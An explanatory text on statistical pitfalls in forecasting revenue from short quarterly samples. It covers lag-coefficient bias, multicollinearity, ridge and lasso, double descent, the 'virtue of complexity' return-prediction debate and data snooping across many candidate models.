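If revenue instead varies independently around a fixed level for each season, its year-on-year changes are correlated only at four quarters, where the correlation is −0.5. *Autocorrelation structure of forecast errors from time-series models* derives this result and applies it to a debate about investors. Earlier researchers had found positive correlations at one to three quarters and a negative one at four, and concluded that investors were using too simple a forecast. But the pattern appeared only for companies whose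 earnings did not need year-on-year differencing, so the researchers' calculation may have created it.

The overlap can also make unrelated series look connected. With 20 independent rows, the correlation between two unrelated series exceeds 0.44 in absolute value about 5% of the time. If both series consist of overlapping year-on-year changes, this happens more than 20% of the time, by a standard approximation. A correlation of 0.5 between year-on-year growth in revenue and in, say, web traffic is therefore weak evidence that the two are related.

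### The bias in an estimated lag coefficient

Momentum coefficients are also too low on average in short samples. If the forecaster estimates both the mean and the coefficient ρ of an AR(1) process from n quarters, then approximately

expected estimate of ρ = ρ − (1 + 3ρ)/n

With a true ρ of 0.8 and 20 quarters, the bias is −3.4/20, or −0.17, so the expected estimate is 0.63. With 40 quarters, the expected estimate is 0.715.

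Roughly half of the bias comes from estimating the mean. A long run of good quarters pulls up the average, so the run looks shorter and weaker than it was. If the mean were known, the bias would be about −2ρ/n, and the expected estimate would be 0.72. *Bias Correction of Persistence Measures in Fractionally Integrated Models* (2013) reports that, for series with very long-lasting dependence, estimated correlations are more biased when the mean is unknown.

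The bias makes forecasts return to the average too quickly. Suppose growth is 10 million above its average this quarter. If ρ is 0.8, the best forecast is 8.0 million above average next quarter and 4.1 million four quarters ahead. With ρ estimated at 0.63, the forecasts are 6.3 and 1.6 million above average. The forecasts are too low during a boom and too high during a slump. One quarter ahead, the bias alone adds about 8% of σ² to the expected squared error.

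Correcting the bias can increase the coefficient's overall error. In *Model-based bias correction for short AR(1) and AR(2) processes*, Sørbye, Nicolau and Rue (2020) consider the linear formula too inaccurate for small samples. They simulated 10,000 series for each of 191 values of ρ and used the results to map each estimate to a corrected one. With 15 observations, the correction removed nearly all the bias, but the coefficient's RMSE rose from 0.263 to 0.286 because the corrected estimates varied more. With 30 observations, it rose only from 0.171 to 0.174.

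The Foster model's φ for the invented company is 0.42 when estimated on all the data. Solving the linear formula for the true value gives about 0.57. The standard error is 0.22, so the forecaster cannot tell whether the company has strong momentum or hardly any.

### Choosing the number of lags

Forecasters can also use AICc to choose the number of lags, with lower scores being better. The table gives the scores for models that predict the invented company's year-on-year changes from up to four of their own lags. Four lags use up the first four of the 20 changes available at the end of year 6, which leaves 16 rows.

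| Lags of year-on-year change | AICc, end of year 5 (12 rows) | AICc, end of year 6 (16 rows) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.86 | 40.88 |
| 1 | 34.25 | 40.72 |
| 2 | 35.12 | 40.19 |
| 3 | 33.93 | 40.15 |
| 4 | 40.80 | 44.55 |

AICc is lowest with no lags at the end of year 5 and with three lags a year later. At that point, the first four candidates are less than one AICc point apart, so one unusual quarter could change the choice again. But the choice affects the forecasts less than this instability suggests. For the first quarter of year 7, the forecasts with no lags and with three lags differ by less than 1 million.

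The choice would still be unreliable with 20 usable rows. When a single lag has no effect, AICc adds it about 12% of the time. When the lag's true coefficient is 0.4, which is substantial momentum, AICc would add it only a little more than a third of the time under a normal approximation. This is partly because the downward bias lowers the expected estimate to 0.29. A forecaster with so few rows has good reason to fix the lags in advance, using lag 4 for a seasonal business and the Foster term if momentum seems likely.

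### Outside predictors that lead revenue

Some outside predictors also work with a lag. If a machinery maker ships most orders about a quarter after receiving them, growth in orders this quarter helps predict growth in revenue next quarter. The forecaster already has the order data at the forecast origin, unless publication is delayed. If a predictor moves at the same time as revenue, the forecaster would have to forecast the predictor first.

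Management guidance, a company's own published forecast, can help more than further lags of revenue. Wu and colleagues gave a language model either a company's revenue history alone or the history plus guidance. The average percentage error was 9.8% with history alone and 6.6% with guidance, even though the second method used only history for quarters in which the company had given no figure.

Forecasters rarely know exactly how far orders lead revenue, so they may try several lags. Including or excluding each of four revenue lags gives 16 possible models. Adding four possible lags of orders raises the number to 256, and four lags of a second indicator raise it to 4,096. With 20 rows, some of these models will fit well by chance. Long lags also reduce the number of usable rows. Year-on-year growth in orders four quarters earlier requires orders from eight quarters before the outcome, which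 leaves only 16 of the company's 24 quarters as rows.

### Using monthly data with few coefficients

Monthly and weekly predictors multiply the coefficients further. Mixed-data sampling (MIDAS) regression, which Ghysels, Santa-Clara and Valkanov introduced in the early 2000s, avoids this by making the weights on successive months follow a simple curve. A version for year-on-year growth is

growth(t) = b0 + b × [w0 × x0 + w1 × x1 + w2 × x2]

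where x0 is the indicator's year-on-year growth in the last month of the quarter, x1 its growth in the month before, and x2 its growth in the first month. The weights add up to 1, and one number, c, determines them all:

wj = exp(c × j) / [exp(0) + exp(c) + exp(2c)]

If c is 0, each month has a weight of one third. If c is −0.51, each month counts about 60% as much as the one after it, so the weights are 51%, 31% and 18%, from the latest month to the earliest. A common variant adds a second shape coefficient so that the weight can peak in the middle.

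MIDAS needs two coefficients besides the intercept. With three months, that is only one fewer than estimating a separate coefficient for each month. The reduction is much larger with 12 months of history or 13 weekly totals, which would otherwise need 12 or 13 coefficients.

Card spending may not need flexible weights, since sales in every month count equally towards quarterly revenue. Flexible weights are more useful for orders, because orders placed early in the quarter are more likely to ship before it ends. But with 20 rows the forecaster may not be able to estimate the curve. If b is close to zero, changing c barely affects the forecasts, so the data contain almost no information about c. If the forecaster instead fixes the weights using knowledge of the business, the predictor adds only one coefficient to the model.

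## Many correlated predictors in a short sample

Multicollinearity means that predictors are so closely correlated that a regression cannot separate their effects. For example, card spending, web traffic and shop visits all tend to rise when a retailer is doing well. To measure the separate effect of each, a forecaster needs quarters in which they moved differently, and a 20-quarter record may contain hardly any.

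The usual measure is the variance inflation factor (VIF). The forecaster regresses one predictor on all the others, takes the R² of that regression and calculates

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

The VIF is the factor by which correlation with the other predictors multiplies a coefficient's variance. With only two predictors, R² is the square of their correlation. At a correlation of 0.95, the VIF is 10.3, so each coefficient's standard error is about 3.2 times as large as with uncorrelated predictors.

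The invented company's data contain a more extreme case. Lag 4 and quarter dummies are two ways to model the seasons, and a forecaster who can't choose between them might include both, along with a trend. But the dummies and the trend explain 98.8% of the variation in lag 4 over the 20 usable rows, which gives lag 4 a VIF of 81. On its own, lag 4 has a coefficient of 1.02 (standard error 0.04). Alongside the dummies and the trend, its coefficient is −0.13 (standard error 0.25). Yet adding lag 4 to the dummies and the trend hardly changes the forecast for the first quarter of year 7, which goes from 143.2 million to 142.9 million.

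### When correlation harms a forecast

Unreliable coefficients can still give a reliable forecast, because their errors may cancel. Suppose two predictors, x1 and x2, each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over 20 training rows, and their correlation r is 0.95. A regression on the two is equivalent to a regression on their sum and their difference:

b1x1 + b2x2 = [(b1 + b2)/2] × (x1 + x2) + [(b1 − b2)/2] × (x1 − x2)

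The sum and the difference are uncorrelated, so the forecaster can treat them separately. The sum has a variance of 2(1 + r), or 3.9, so its squares add up to 20 × 3.9 = 78 over the 20 training rows. The difference has a variance of 2(1 − r), or 0.1, so its squares add up to 2. The variance of each estimated coefficient is σ² divided by that total, which gives σ²/78 for the sum and σ²/2 for the difference.

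If both predictors rise by one unit, their sum rises by 2 and their difference stays the same. Uncertainty about the slopes then adds 2² × σ²/78, or about 0.05σ², to the forecast variance. If one rises and the other falls by one unit, their difference changes by 2 and their sum stays the same, so uncertainty about the slopes adds 2² × σ²/2, or 2σ². Estimating the intercept adds another 0.05σ² in both cases.

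A difference of 2 is more than six standard deviations from its average, so it should almost never occur while the correlation lasts. Over quarters that resemble the training ones, slope uncertainty adds 0.1σ² on average, whatever the correlation. If the two predictors became unrelated, as card spending and shop visits could in a lockdown, it would add 1.03σ² on average, about ten times as much. A high VIF is therefore a poor reason to drop a predictor from a forecasting model, but it shows how much the model depends on the predictors continuing to move together.

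### More coefficients than rows

Least squares has no unique solution when a regression has more coefficients than rows. Suppose a forecaster regresses revenue on card spending and web traffic, with no intercept and only one quarter of data. In that quarter, card spending was 1 unit above average, web traffic was 2 units above, and revenue was 10 million above. Coefficients of 10 and 0 fit perfectly, and so do 0 and 5, or 2 and 4. If card spending is 2 units above average next quarter and web traffic is 1 unit above, the three revenue forecasts are 20, 5 and 8 million above average.

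The same happens in any larger regression with too few rows. Some combination of changes to the coefficients leaves the prediction for every training row the same, and so does any multiple of it. Choosing among the perfect fits therefore requires another rule. A common rule is to take the fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. In the example, those coefficients are 2 and 4.

### Dropping or combining predictors

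The simplest remedy is to drop one of the two correlated predictors. The remaining predictor captures most of the dropped one's effect because the two usually move together. With a correlation of 0.95, the part it misses adds 0.0975 times the dropped predictor's squared coefficient to the error variance. Keeping both predictors instead adds about σ²/16, because a second coefficient has to be estimated from 20 rows. If σ is 4 million dollars, dropping a predictor improves the forecast on average unless a one-standard-deviation change in that predictor, with the other held fixed, shifts the outcome by more than 3.2 million dollars.

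Averaging the two standardised predictors is safer when they measure roughly the same thing. This treats their coefficients as equal, which makes the forecast worse only to the extent that the coefficients differ. In the same example, they would have to differ by more than 6.3 million before estimating them separately improved the forecast. Calculating the average also uses no revenue data, although choosing which predictors to average may.

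Principal components extend this idea to many predictors. Among weighted sums of the predictors whose weights have the same overall size, the first component is the one with the largest variance. The second has the largest variance among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. With x1 and x2, the first component is proportional to their sum and accounts for 97.5% of their total variance. Economists often call such components factors and interpret them as broad forces that affect many series, such as the business cycle.

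A regression on one or two factors needs few coefficients, and the forecaster can calculate the factors without knowing revenue. The method assumes that whatever moves the predictors most also moves the outcome. This assumption can fail with short and long interest rates. They usually rise and fall together, so the first component is close to their average, but economists have long used the gap between them to predict recessions. Keeping more components would recover the gap but add coefficients, and the forecaster must also choose how many to keep using the same 20 rows.

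### Ridge regression

Ridge regression keeps every predictor but restrains its coefficient. It minimises

sum of squared errors + λ × sum of squared coefficients

The penalty usually leaves out the intercept. The forecaster standardises the predictors first because the size of each coefficient depends on its predictor's units. A λ of 0 gives ordinary least squares, and a very large λ gives a forecast equal to the average outcome.

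Ridge multiplies the coefficient of each principal component by s / (s + λ), where s is the component's sum of squares over the training rows. For x1 and x2, s is 39 for the common movement and 1 for the difference. With λ = 4, ridge keeps 91% of the estimated effect of the common movement and 20% of the estimated effect of the difference. It therefore shrinks most the effects about which the data contain the least information.

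The effective degrees of freedom of a shrunken model measure how strongly its fitted values respond to the outcomes, expressed as an equivalent number of freely estimated coefficients. For ridge, they equal 1 for the intercept plus the sum of the shrinkage factors. In this example they are 1 + 0.91 + 0.20 ≈ 2.1, compared with 3 for least squares.

Ridge suits a situation in which many predictors have small effects. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, use a large-sample formula for the best penalty with uncorrelated predictors. In terms of λ, it is

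best λ = p × σ² / (sum of squared true coefficients)

A λ of 4 would suit two predictors that each have a true coefficient of half σ. If neither has any effect, the best penalty is infinite. The forecaster doesn't know the true coefficients or σ², so he or she usually chooses λ by cross-validation, which relies on the same few errors needed to choose the lags. Fixing λ in advance from experience with similar companies is a reasonable alternative.

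### Lasso and near-duplicates

The lasso replaces the squared coefficients in the penalty with their absolute values:

sum of squared errors + λ × sum of absolute coefficients

This change lets the lasso set some coefficients to exactly zero, so it selects predictors as well as shrinking their coefficients. It works best when a few predictors have substantial effects and the rest have almost none.

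The lasso's choice among near-duplicate predictors is unstable. As the forecaster lowers λ from a high value, the first predictor to enter is the one most strongly correlated with the outcome in the training rows. Suppose x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.95, only x1 has a true effect, and x2 is correlated with the outcome only through x1. With 20 rows, normal errors and a coefficient of half σ on x1, x2 enters first about 36% of the time. With a coefficient of a full σ, it still enters first about 24% of the time.

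Adding a quarter of data can therefore replace card spending with web traffic in the model even though nothing has changed at the company. The forecasts may barely change as long as the two series move together. But a manager who treats the selected predictors as evidence of what drives sales will be misled, and the forecasts could become less accurate if the series stop moving together. The elastic net, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties, tends to keep near-duplicate predictors together, but it has a second setting to tune.

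### Averaging small models

A forecaster can also run a separate regression on each predictor and average the forecasts with equal weights, which leaves nothing to tune. The table compares this method with the others for x1 and x2. The variances are the amounts that slope uncertainty adds to a forecast, and the percentages show how much of the true effect each method captures on average.

| Method | Added variance, both rise | Effect captured | Added variance, moving apart | Effect captured |
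|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.051σ² | 100% | 2.00σ² | 100% |
| Ridge, λ = 4 | 0.042σ² | 91% | 0.08σ² | 20% |
| Average of two regressions | 0.049σ² | 97.5% | 0.001σ² | 2.5% |
| One coefficient for the sum | 0.051σ² | 100% | 0 | 0% |

When predictors are near-duplicates, averaging small models gives almost the same forecast as averaging the predictors. But with ten uncorrelated predictors, each in its own model, the average captures only a tenth of each predictor's effect. A forecaster could weight the ten models unequally, but those weights would be more coefficients to estimate from the same short sample.

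Equal weighting has done well when individual predictors are weak. Rapach, Strauss and Zhou (2010) averaged one-predictor forecasts of US stock returns, and Guo and colleagues cite this study as evidence that such combinations consistently beat the historical average.

### Whether a few predictors are enough

The lasso assumes a sparse model, with a few non-zero coefficients, while ridge and factor models assume a dense one, with many small coefficients. Economists disagree about which assumption fits their data.

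De Mol, Giannone and Reichlin (2008), in *Forecasting Using a Large Number of Predictors*, compared ridge, lasso and principal-component forecasts on 131 monthly US series. The forecasts were about equally accurate and highly correlated with one another. Small changes to the data, such as a longer sample or additional series, altered which predictors the lasso selected. This is what the near-duplicates example would suggest, because many different small sets of indicators can capture the common movement in the whole collection.

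Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021) tested sparsity more directly in *Economic Predictions with Big Data: The Illusion of Sparsity*. Two of their six data sets are small. One has 68 annual observations of US stock returns and 16 predictors, and the other has growth rates for 90 countries and 60 predictors. Their model estimates the share of predictors that have an effect and how much to shrink their coefficients. In most of the data sets, the probability was spread over many models, often with many predictors. It should have concentrated on one small set of predictors if that set were clearly the right one.

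Fava and Lopes (2021) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity* that this result is sensitive to the distribution assumed for the coefficients before seeing the data. Their objection matters more in short samples, where there is too little data to outweigh that assumption. Correlated predictors also make the result ambiguous. If only card spending matters but web traffic is a near-duplicate, the probability will spread over models with either one, even though the true model is sparse.

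A forecaster does not need to settle whether the true model is sparse or dense. Spreading the coefficients over near-duplicate predictors does little harm if it is sparse, whereas selecting one of them relies on a choice that the data can't support. *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?* also favours the dense approach, since it found that the standard factor model was the best way to restrain coefficients. Its monthly data cover several decades, though, and a forecaster with 20 quarters of data could use no more than one or two factors.

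### Double descent

Double descent is the second fall in error once predictors outnumber rows. It is easiest to calculate with n rows, p independent standardised normal predictors and no intercept. When p is above n, the forecaster uses the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Economists call this ridgeless regression because it is the limit of ridge regression as the penalty λ approaches zero.

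When p is below n − 1, misestimated coefficients add the usual σ² × p / (n − p − 1) to the expected squared error. When p is above n + 1 and none of the predictors has any effect, they add σ² × n / (p − n − 1). If the predictors do have effects, ridgeless regression captures on average only n/p of each. With 12 rows the figures are:

| Predictors | Added error with no true effects | Share of true effects captured |
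|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.20σ² | 100% |
| 9 | 4.50σ² | 100% |
| 11 to 13 | Infinite | 92–100% |
| 15 | 6.00σ² | 80% |
| 24 | 1.09σ² | 50% |
| 60 | 0.26σ² | 20% |
| 600 | 0.02σ² | 2% |
| 12,000 | 0.001σ² | 0.1% |

In the lecture slides *The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly (2025) explains the second fall. When p equals n, only one set of coefficients fits the sample perfectly, and those coefficients can be very large. Each added predictor allows more perfect fits, and the smallest coefficients that fit perfectly get smaller. The coefficients therefore shrink even though the forecaster has set no penalty.

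With 12,000 independent predictors, the forecasts add little error because they are almost zero. For the 240 series and 40-quarter windows in *Double Descent and Benign Overfitting in Macroeconomic Forecasting*, the formulas give an added error of 0.20σ², with 17% of the true relationship captured. Real economic series share common movements, and ridgeless regression shrinks the effects of these movements much less, so it can capture more of a true relationship than the table implies.

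The second fall in error does not show up in the effective degrees of freedom, because a perfect fit to 12 rows has 12 degrees of freedom whether the model has 12 predictors or 12,000. Patil and colleagues therefore propose a version of the measure based on the error for new rows.

### 12,000 features and 12 months of returns

The most disputed use of such models is forecasting the stock market. Malamud, Kelly and Zhou (2024), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, argue that simple models severely understate how predictable returns are, compared with models that have more parameters than observations. They forecast the monthly return on an index of US shares from 1926 to 2020, using 15 variables, including interest rates, inflation and last month's return.

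Random Fourier features turn the 15 variables into thousands of predictors. For each feature, the computer draws 15 random weights, adds up the weighted variables and takes the sine of the total. The weights stay fixed, and ridge regression estimates one coefficient per feature. The most extreme version has 12,000 features and a sliding window of 12 months.

Malamud and colleagues judge the forecasts mainly by a trading strategy that holds more of the market when the forecast return is higher. The strategy's Sharpe ratio (its average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns) rises with the number of features and, according to Kelly, reaches about 0.4 a year. Its alpha, the part of its average return that exposure to the market does not explain, has a t-statistic of 2.9, above the roughly 2 needed for significance at the 5% level.

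A good Sharpe ratio does not imply a small forecast error. Multiplying every forecast by ten would leave the ratio unchanged but make the RMSE far worse, so the result is weak evidence about revenue forecasts, where size matters. The benefit also does not grow indefinitely. *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025), which uses this design, stops at 600 features because the gains disappear beyond about 50 features per month of training data.

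### Nagel's explanation

Most of the 15 variables change slowly and returns are extremely noisy, so conventional estimates would need decades of data to detect a relationship between the variables and returns. Nagel (2025) argues in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* that the model does not detect such a relationship in 12 months of data and that its success has a mechanical cause.

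Whenever a ridgeless regression has more predictors than rows, its forecast is a weighted sum of the outcomes in the training window. The weights depend on how closely the current predictors resemble those that preceded each outcome. With thousands of random Fourier features, the similarity between two months is approximately

similarity = exp(−2 × squared distance between their 15 variables)

Slow-moving variables are usually closest to their most recent values. If the squared distance is 0.1 for last month and 0.5 for an earlier month, the similarities are 0.82 and 0.37. The regression adjusts for the similarity among the past months, but the most recent returns still tend to get the largest weights. Following recent returns is a momentum strategy, a bet that a rising market will keep rising.

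The weights also depend on how much the variables fluctuate. If both squared distances double in a turbulent period, the similarities fall to 0.67 and 0.14, and the strategy takes a smaller position. Nagel calls the combination volatility-timed momentum.

Nagel built a simple version to check this. It weights the latest month's return by 12/78, the one before by 11/78 and so on down to 1/78, then divides the total by the average variance of the 15 variables. This rule's alpha has a t-statistic of 3.7, compared with 2.4 for the 12,000-feature model in the same test. Controlling for the simple rule as well as the market reduces the large model's alpha by about two-thirds and its t-statistic to 0.9.

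The large model may have matched a simple rule because it had learned the pattern from the data. To test this, Nagel added an artificial component to the returns so that rises tended to precede falls. A model that had learned momentum from the original data should have stopped trading on it. The large model still took the same kind of positions and lost money, with an alpha t-statistic of −1.8.

In another test, Nagel kept the real returns but randomly flipped the sign of each predictor's monthly surprises. This preserved how slowly the predictors moved and how volatile each period was, but removed most of their information about returns. The information ratio, which is alpha relative to its volatility, fell only from 0.255 to 0.228.

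The original theory also gives grounds for doubt. Nagel points out that, with ten features per observation, the theory implies a Sharpe ratio about a seventh as high as an investor who knew the true relationship could achieve. In the published calibration, the implied ratio is 0.05. If that is monthly, it is about 0.17 a year, less than half the ratio reported for the real data.

### The reply

Kelly and Malamud (2025) maintain in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* that the criticisms have little bearing on the theory or the evidence. 양 (2025) summarises their answers in *Virtue of Complexity*, a seminar presentation at Seoul National University. When Kelly and Malamud replaced the predictors with artificial ones that moved just as slowly but were unrelated to returns, the forecasting power disappeared. They consider it unsurprising that a model fails to detect a pattern when only the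 returns have been altered, and they describe the simple momentum rule as a distillation of the large model.

The artificial predictors are the most direct answer, but Nagel notes that their surprises had constant volatility, so the test removed the volatility timing along with any real information. Switching the signs leaves the volatility in place, and most of the performance remained in that test. Neither test rules out the possibility that the volatility of the variables itself helps to predict returns.

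The distillation argument is partly right. An investor in 1930 did not have the simple rule, and a researcher who designs a benchmark after seeing a strategy's returns has an advantage. But the argument does not explain why the large model's positions kept following momentum in data that contained reversals.

When Buncic (2025) included an intercept and averaged the forecasts over many random draws of the features before calculating the Sharpe ratio, the advantage of complexity disappeared. Kelly and Malamud answer that an average of many small models is itself a complex model. This is true if complexity means the number of coefficients, but if so, a forecaster can get the benefit of complexity by averaging regressions that are each simple enough to check.

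### The past 12 months' average

Guo and colleagues use the average return over the same 12-month window as their benchmark, which long predates the large model. They prove that if no feature has any effect, the best ridge penalty is infinite in large samples, and the forecast becomes that average. They then add an intercept, which the original regressions lacked, and repeat the tests for 1931 to 2020. In the table, R² measures the reduction in squared error relative to the 12-month average, and the t-statistics are for alpha.

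| Forecast | R² | Sharpe ratio | t, given the market | t, given the market and the 12-month average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-month average | 0 | 0.43 | 2.70 | – |
| 12,000 features, ridgeless | −0.01 | 0.45 | 3.18 | 1.46 |
| 12,000 features, fixed penalty | 0.00 | 0.45 | 2.91 | 1.16 |
| 12,000 features, tuned penalty | −0.01 | 0.43 | 2.82 | 0.69 |

The 12-month average has a slightly lower squared error than the ridgeless and tuned models, and the Sharpe ratios are nearly equal. Holding the market had a Sharpe ratio of 0.51, higher than any of them. The 12-month average is a momentum forecast, so this result largely agrees with Nagel's. The average had a Sharpe ratio of 0.52 before 1975, compared with 0.46 for the market, but only 0.35 from 1975 on, compared with 0.56 for the market. The large model also did worse in the later period.

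The tuned penalty shows how little 12 rows of data can determine. At each date, Guo and colleagues trained the model on 11 months and chose the penalty that best forecast the twelfth, so the choice depended on a single forecast error. This procedure selected the largest available penalty in 48% of months. The model had 12,000 coefficients, but its median effective degrees of freedom were 2.5, including the intercept, so by this measure it was close to a one-predictor regression. With 60-month windows, the median was 21.

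The missing intercept matters because the scaled returns in the original regressions averaged 0.16, which is far from zero. Without an intercept, the features have to reproduce that average. When Guo and colleagues centred the features, which prevented this, the ridgeless Sharpe ratio fell from 0.40 to 0.18.

The 12-month average explains the original specification, which has no intercept, less completely than the version with one. Without the intercept, the ridgeless strategy's returns have a correlation of 0.38 with those of the average, compared with 0.86 when it is included. The remaining alpha has a t-statistic of 1.88, just short of significance at the 5% level, and volatility timing may account for some of it. Nagel still sees good reason to expect large models with suitable shrinkage to beat small ones. But the same mechanical momentum appeared with windows of 60 and 120 months, and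 Nagel warns that even several decades of returns may be too few for so many predictors.

A much longer training window would let the model find distant months that resemble the present, but those months may come from a different economy. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (Capponi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) chooses the model and the window together. Across 17 US industry portfolios from 1990 to 2016, this method achieved an R² of 0.049 against a forecast of zero, 14% higher than the best fixed window. In the 1990 recession, its R² was 0.027, compared with 0.009 for the shortest fixed window and negative values for the medium and long windows. The method trains on daily returns, so even a short window contains many rows.

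A revenue forecaster with 20 quarters of data and hundreds of slow-moving indicators faces the same mechanical effect as the stock-market model, so the growth forecast may be little more than a weighted average of recent growth. Repeating the rolling test with the signs of the indicators' surprises switched at random would help reveal this. If the RMSE hardly changes, the forecaster can discard the indicators and use the average.

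## Choosing among many models with the same test quarters

With four possible lags each of revenue, orders and a second indicator, a forecaster can choose among 4,096 models. Trying even 20 of them on the same eight test quarters and keeping the best makes those quarters part of the model-building. The chosen model's low error is then partly luck that won't carry over to new quarters. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, calls this reuse of data "data snooping" and considers it practically unavoidable with time series, because there is usually only one history to study.

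### How lucky the best of many models looks

Suppose a forecaster tests 100 predictors that have nothing to do with revenue or with one another. Each has a 5% chance of passing a test at the 5% level, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, and on average five pass. With 20 rows, the strongest of the 100 typically has a correlation of about 0.58 with revenue, so a regression on that predictor alone has an R² of 0.34.

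The simplest safeguard is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 100 predictors and a 5% level, each predictor must pass at the 0.05% level. With 20 rows, the correlation needed rises from 0.44 to about 0.71, which few genuine predictors of revenue growth would reach.

The lowest test error among many models likewise tends to understate that model's true error. Suppose 20 models are equally accurate, each with a true MSE of τ², and their errors are independent and normal. Over eight quarters, any one model has a 3.4% chance of a test MSE below 0.30τ². The chance that none of the 20 falls that low is 0.966²⁰, or about one half. The model with the lowest test MSE therefore has a median test MSE of about 0.30τ², which makes its RMSE about 45% too low. The table gives that model's median test MSE as a percentage of its true MSE.

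| Models tried | 8 test quarters | 12 test quarters | 40 test quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 95% | 98% |
| 5 | 48% | 57% | 75% |
| 20 | 30% | 40% | 63% |
| 100 | 18% | 27% | 53% |

Choosing the winner does not make future forecasts worse in this example, because all the models are equally good. But a manager who plans around the winner's test error will hold too little cash or stock in reserve. When the models differ in accuracy, a worse one can also win by luck.

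The invented company's forecaster has tried more than a dozen methods on years 5 and 6, and the Foster model had the lowest RMSE, 2.9 million. That figure probably underestimates the model's error in year 7.

### When the candidates are similar

The test errors of candidate models are rarely independent. Two revenue models that both include lag 4 will both miss when a large customer leaves, so one is unlikely to score much better than the other by chance. If the 20 models have independent errors, the winner's test MSE averages 0.31 of its true value. That average rises to roughly 0.64 if every pair of models has an error correlation of 0.9, and to about 0.88 if the correlation is 0.99.

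Similarity among the models reduces only the bias from choosing among them. If the eight quarters happened to be easy to forecast, all 20 models will look too accurate, and comparing them with one another will not reveal the problem.

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) studied the effect in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* by comparing 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. This similarity helps explain why researchers who built new test sets for such benchmarks found little or no overfitting to the old ones, despite years of reuse. But the ImageNet test set has 50,000 images, and the same similarity gives far less protection against overfitting with only eight quarters.

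The possible error in measured accuracy also depends on whether the forecaster fixed the list of candidates beforehand. For k models chosen without looking at the n test cases, Mania and colleagues give an error that grows with √(log k / n). If the forecaster uses each result to decide what to try next, the error can grow as fast as √(k/n). Going from 20 models to 400 multiplies the first quantity by about 1.4 and the second by about 4.5. The worse case can arise when a forecaster tries many arbitrary adjustments, keeps the ones that happened to reduce the test error and combines them. Revising a revenue model a few times after looking at its test errors comes close to this.

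### A third set of quarters

The standard remedy is to divide the data into three parts. The forecaster estimates every model on the training quarters, chooses one based on the validation quarters, and measures its error once, on test quarters that had no influence on the choice.

With 24 quarters and a model that uses lag 4, the 20 usable rows might be split into 12 for training, four for validation and four for testing. Choosing between two models on four validation quarters is not much better than tossing a coin. If one model's true MSE is 20% lower than the other's, it will have the lower validation MSE only 58% of the time when the two models' errors are independent, and 68% of the time when their correlation is 0.9. The test MSE is just as unreliable, because with four independent normal errors it can easily fall anywhere between 0.12 and 2.8 times the true value.

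Nested validation makes fuller use of the rows. At each origin of a rolling test, it chooses the model again using only the rows known by then, as in the earlier example that chose the number of lags by leave-one-out. The outer test still has eight errors, and no outcome influences the choice of the model that forecasts it.

The inner test takes little computing time but leaves few rows for training. With 20 candidates, eight origins and four inner validation quarters, the forecaster fits 640 small regressions. At the end of year 4 there are 12 rows, so holding out four quarters leaves eight for the first inner fit. Training on eight rows instead of 12 nearly doubles the expected MSE of a regression with four predictors, so the inner test would often reject a model that could have done well with all the available rows. Leave-one-out avoids most of that loss of accuracy but brings back the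 problems of training on later quarters.

Nested validation also fails if the forecaster looks at the eight outer errors, adds a new candidate and starts again, because the outer quarters are then being used as validation quarters.

### The Bureau of Economic Analysis study

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which produces the country's GDP figures, faced this problem with somewhat longer series and far more models. It has to publish its first GDP estimate before some of the source data arrive. One late source, the Census Bureau's Quarterly Services Survey, is complete only 75 days after the quarter ends. BEA uses the survey to estimate about $4.2 trillion of annual consumer spending on services, and has to revise its first estimates of that spending when the survey comes in.

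In *Off to the Races*, first presented at a conference in 2019, Chen, Dunn and colleagues (2022) tried to reduce those revisions by predicting the survey. They had 188 series of revenue and expenditure for service industries, each with 31 quarters of growth rates from 2010 to 2018. They considered 1,180 variables from official employment and price data, card transactions processed by First Data, Google search volumes, and lags of the survey.

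They combined nine forecasting methods with different combinations of data and two ways of choosing variables, either using all of them or keeping only those related to the relevant industry. This produced 393 models for each series, or 73,884 in all. Each model forecast the last 12 quarters one at a time from an expanding window.

Chen and colleagues did not keep a separate test set because they judged that dividing about 30 quarters three ways would leave no part large enough to support conclusions with reasonable statistical power. They also declined to name a best model for each series, calling that "foolhardy" with 12 validation quarters. At least one model beat the BEA's existing method for each of the 71 spending components they examined, a finding they describe as overly optimistic for so small a sample. With this many attempts, some models would beat the existing method by luck.

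Instead, they reported how the models performed as a whole. They used a regression on all 73,884 RMSEs to estimate the average effect of each modelling choice, allowing for some industries being harder to predict. The table shows some of these effects in percentage points of quarterly growth. A negative number means a smaller error.

| Choice | Compared with | Change in RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Stepwise regression | −0.56 |
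| Gradient boosting | Stepwise regression | −0.43 |
| Lasso | Stepwise regression | −0.16 |
| Ridge | Stepwise regression | +0.04 |
| Single regression tree | Stepwise regression | +0.69 |
| Average of last four quarters | Stepwise regression | +2.16 |
| Employment data | Search data | −0.97 |
| Lags of the series | Search data | −0.87 |
| Card data | Search data | −0.81 |
| Consumer prices | Search data | −0.39 |

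The two best methods are ensembles, which combine many models. The random forest in this study averages 500 regression trees, each grown on a random resample of the quarters with randomly drawn predictors. Gradient boosting adds small trees one after another, each fitted to the errors left by the previous trees. Stepwise regression, the baseline, adds predictors one by one according to their fit in the training rows.

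Employment data and lags, both long available to the public, improved accuracy more than the newer card and search data. The card data did almost as well, though, and the 0.16-point gap between employment and card data is not large compared with standard errors of about 0.1 on each estimate. More data gave diminishing returns, and adding search data to another source made the average forecast worse.

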